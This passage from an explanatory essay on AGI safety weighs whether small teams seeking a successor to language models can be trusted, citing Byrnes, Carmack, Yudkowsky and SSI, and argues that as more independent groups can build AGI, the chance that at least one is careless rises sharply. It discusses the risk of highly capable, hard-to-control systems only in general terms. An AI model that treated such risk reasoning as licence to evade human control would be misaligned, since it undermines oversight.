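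Byrnes is sceptical of safety claims from researchers looking for a successor to language models. He says almost everyone doing the work he considers most dangerous describes it in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks they are usually sincere but mistaken. A system that is easier to understand than a language model may still be dangerous if it is also much more capable.

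Defenders of small ventures can reply that founders' opinions about a distant technology are a poor guide to what they would do with a working one. Carmack, for instance, would put off safety research but doesn't dismiss it. A small team can also change direction quickly. Yudkowsky abandoned his plan without a regulator telling him to, and SSI's founders made safety part of their company's purpose.

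Good intentions may not be enough to make small builders safe. Yudkowsky meant well when he made the plans he later judged disastrous. Carmack's approach also assumes there will be time between the first clear signs of AGI and a dangerous system, but Byrnes expects two years at most and perhaps almost none.

The chance that a careless group could build AGI grows with the number of groups able to build it. Suppose each group has a 95% chance of taking adequate care. If only one group can build AGI, there is a 5% chance that it will be careless. If 72 can, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one will be careless is about 97.5% (1 − 0.95^72). A good record among the best-known founders would therefore be some reassurance about whoever builds AGI first, but much less about the groups that copy it later, because safety would then depend on the least careful group.
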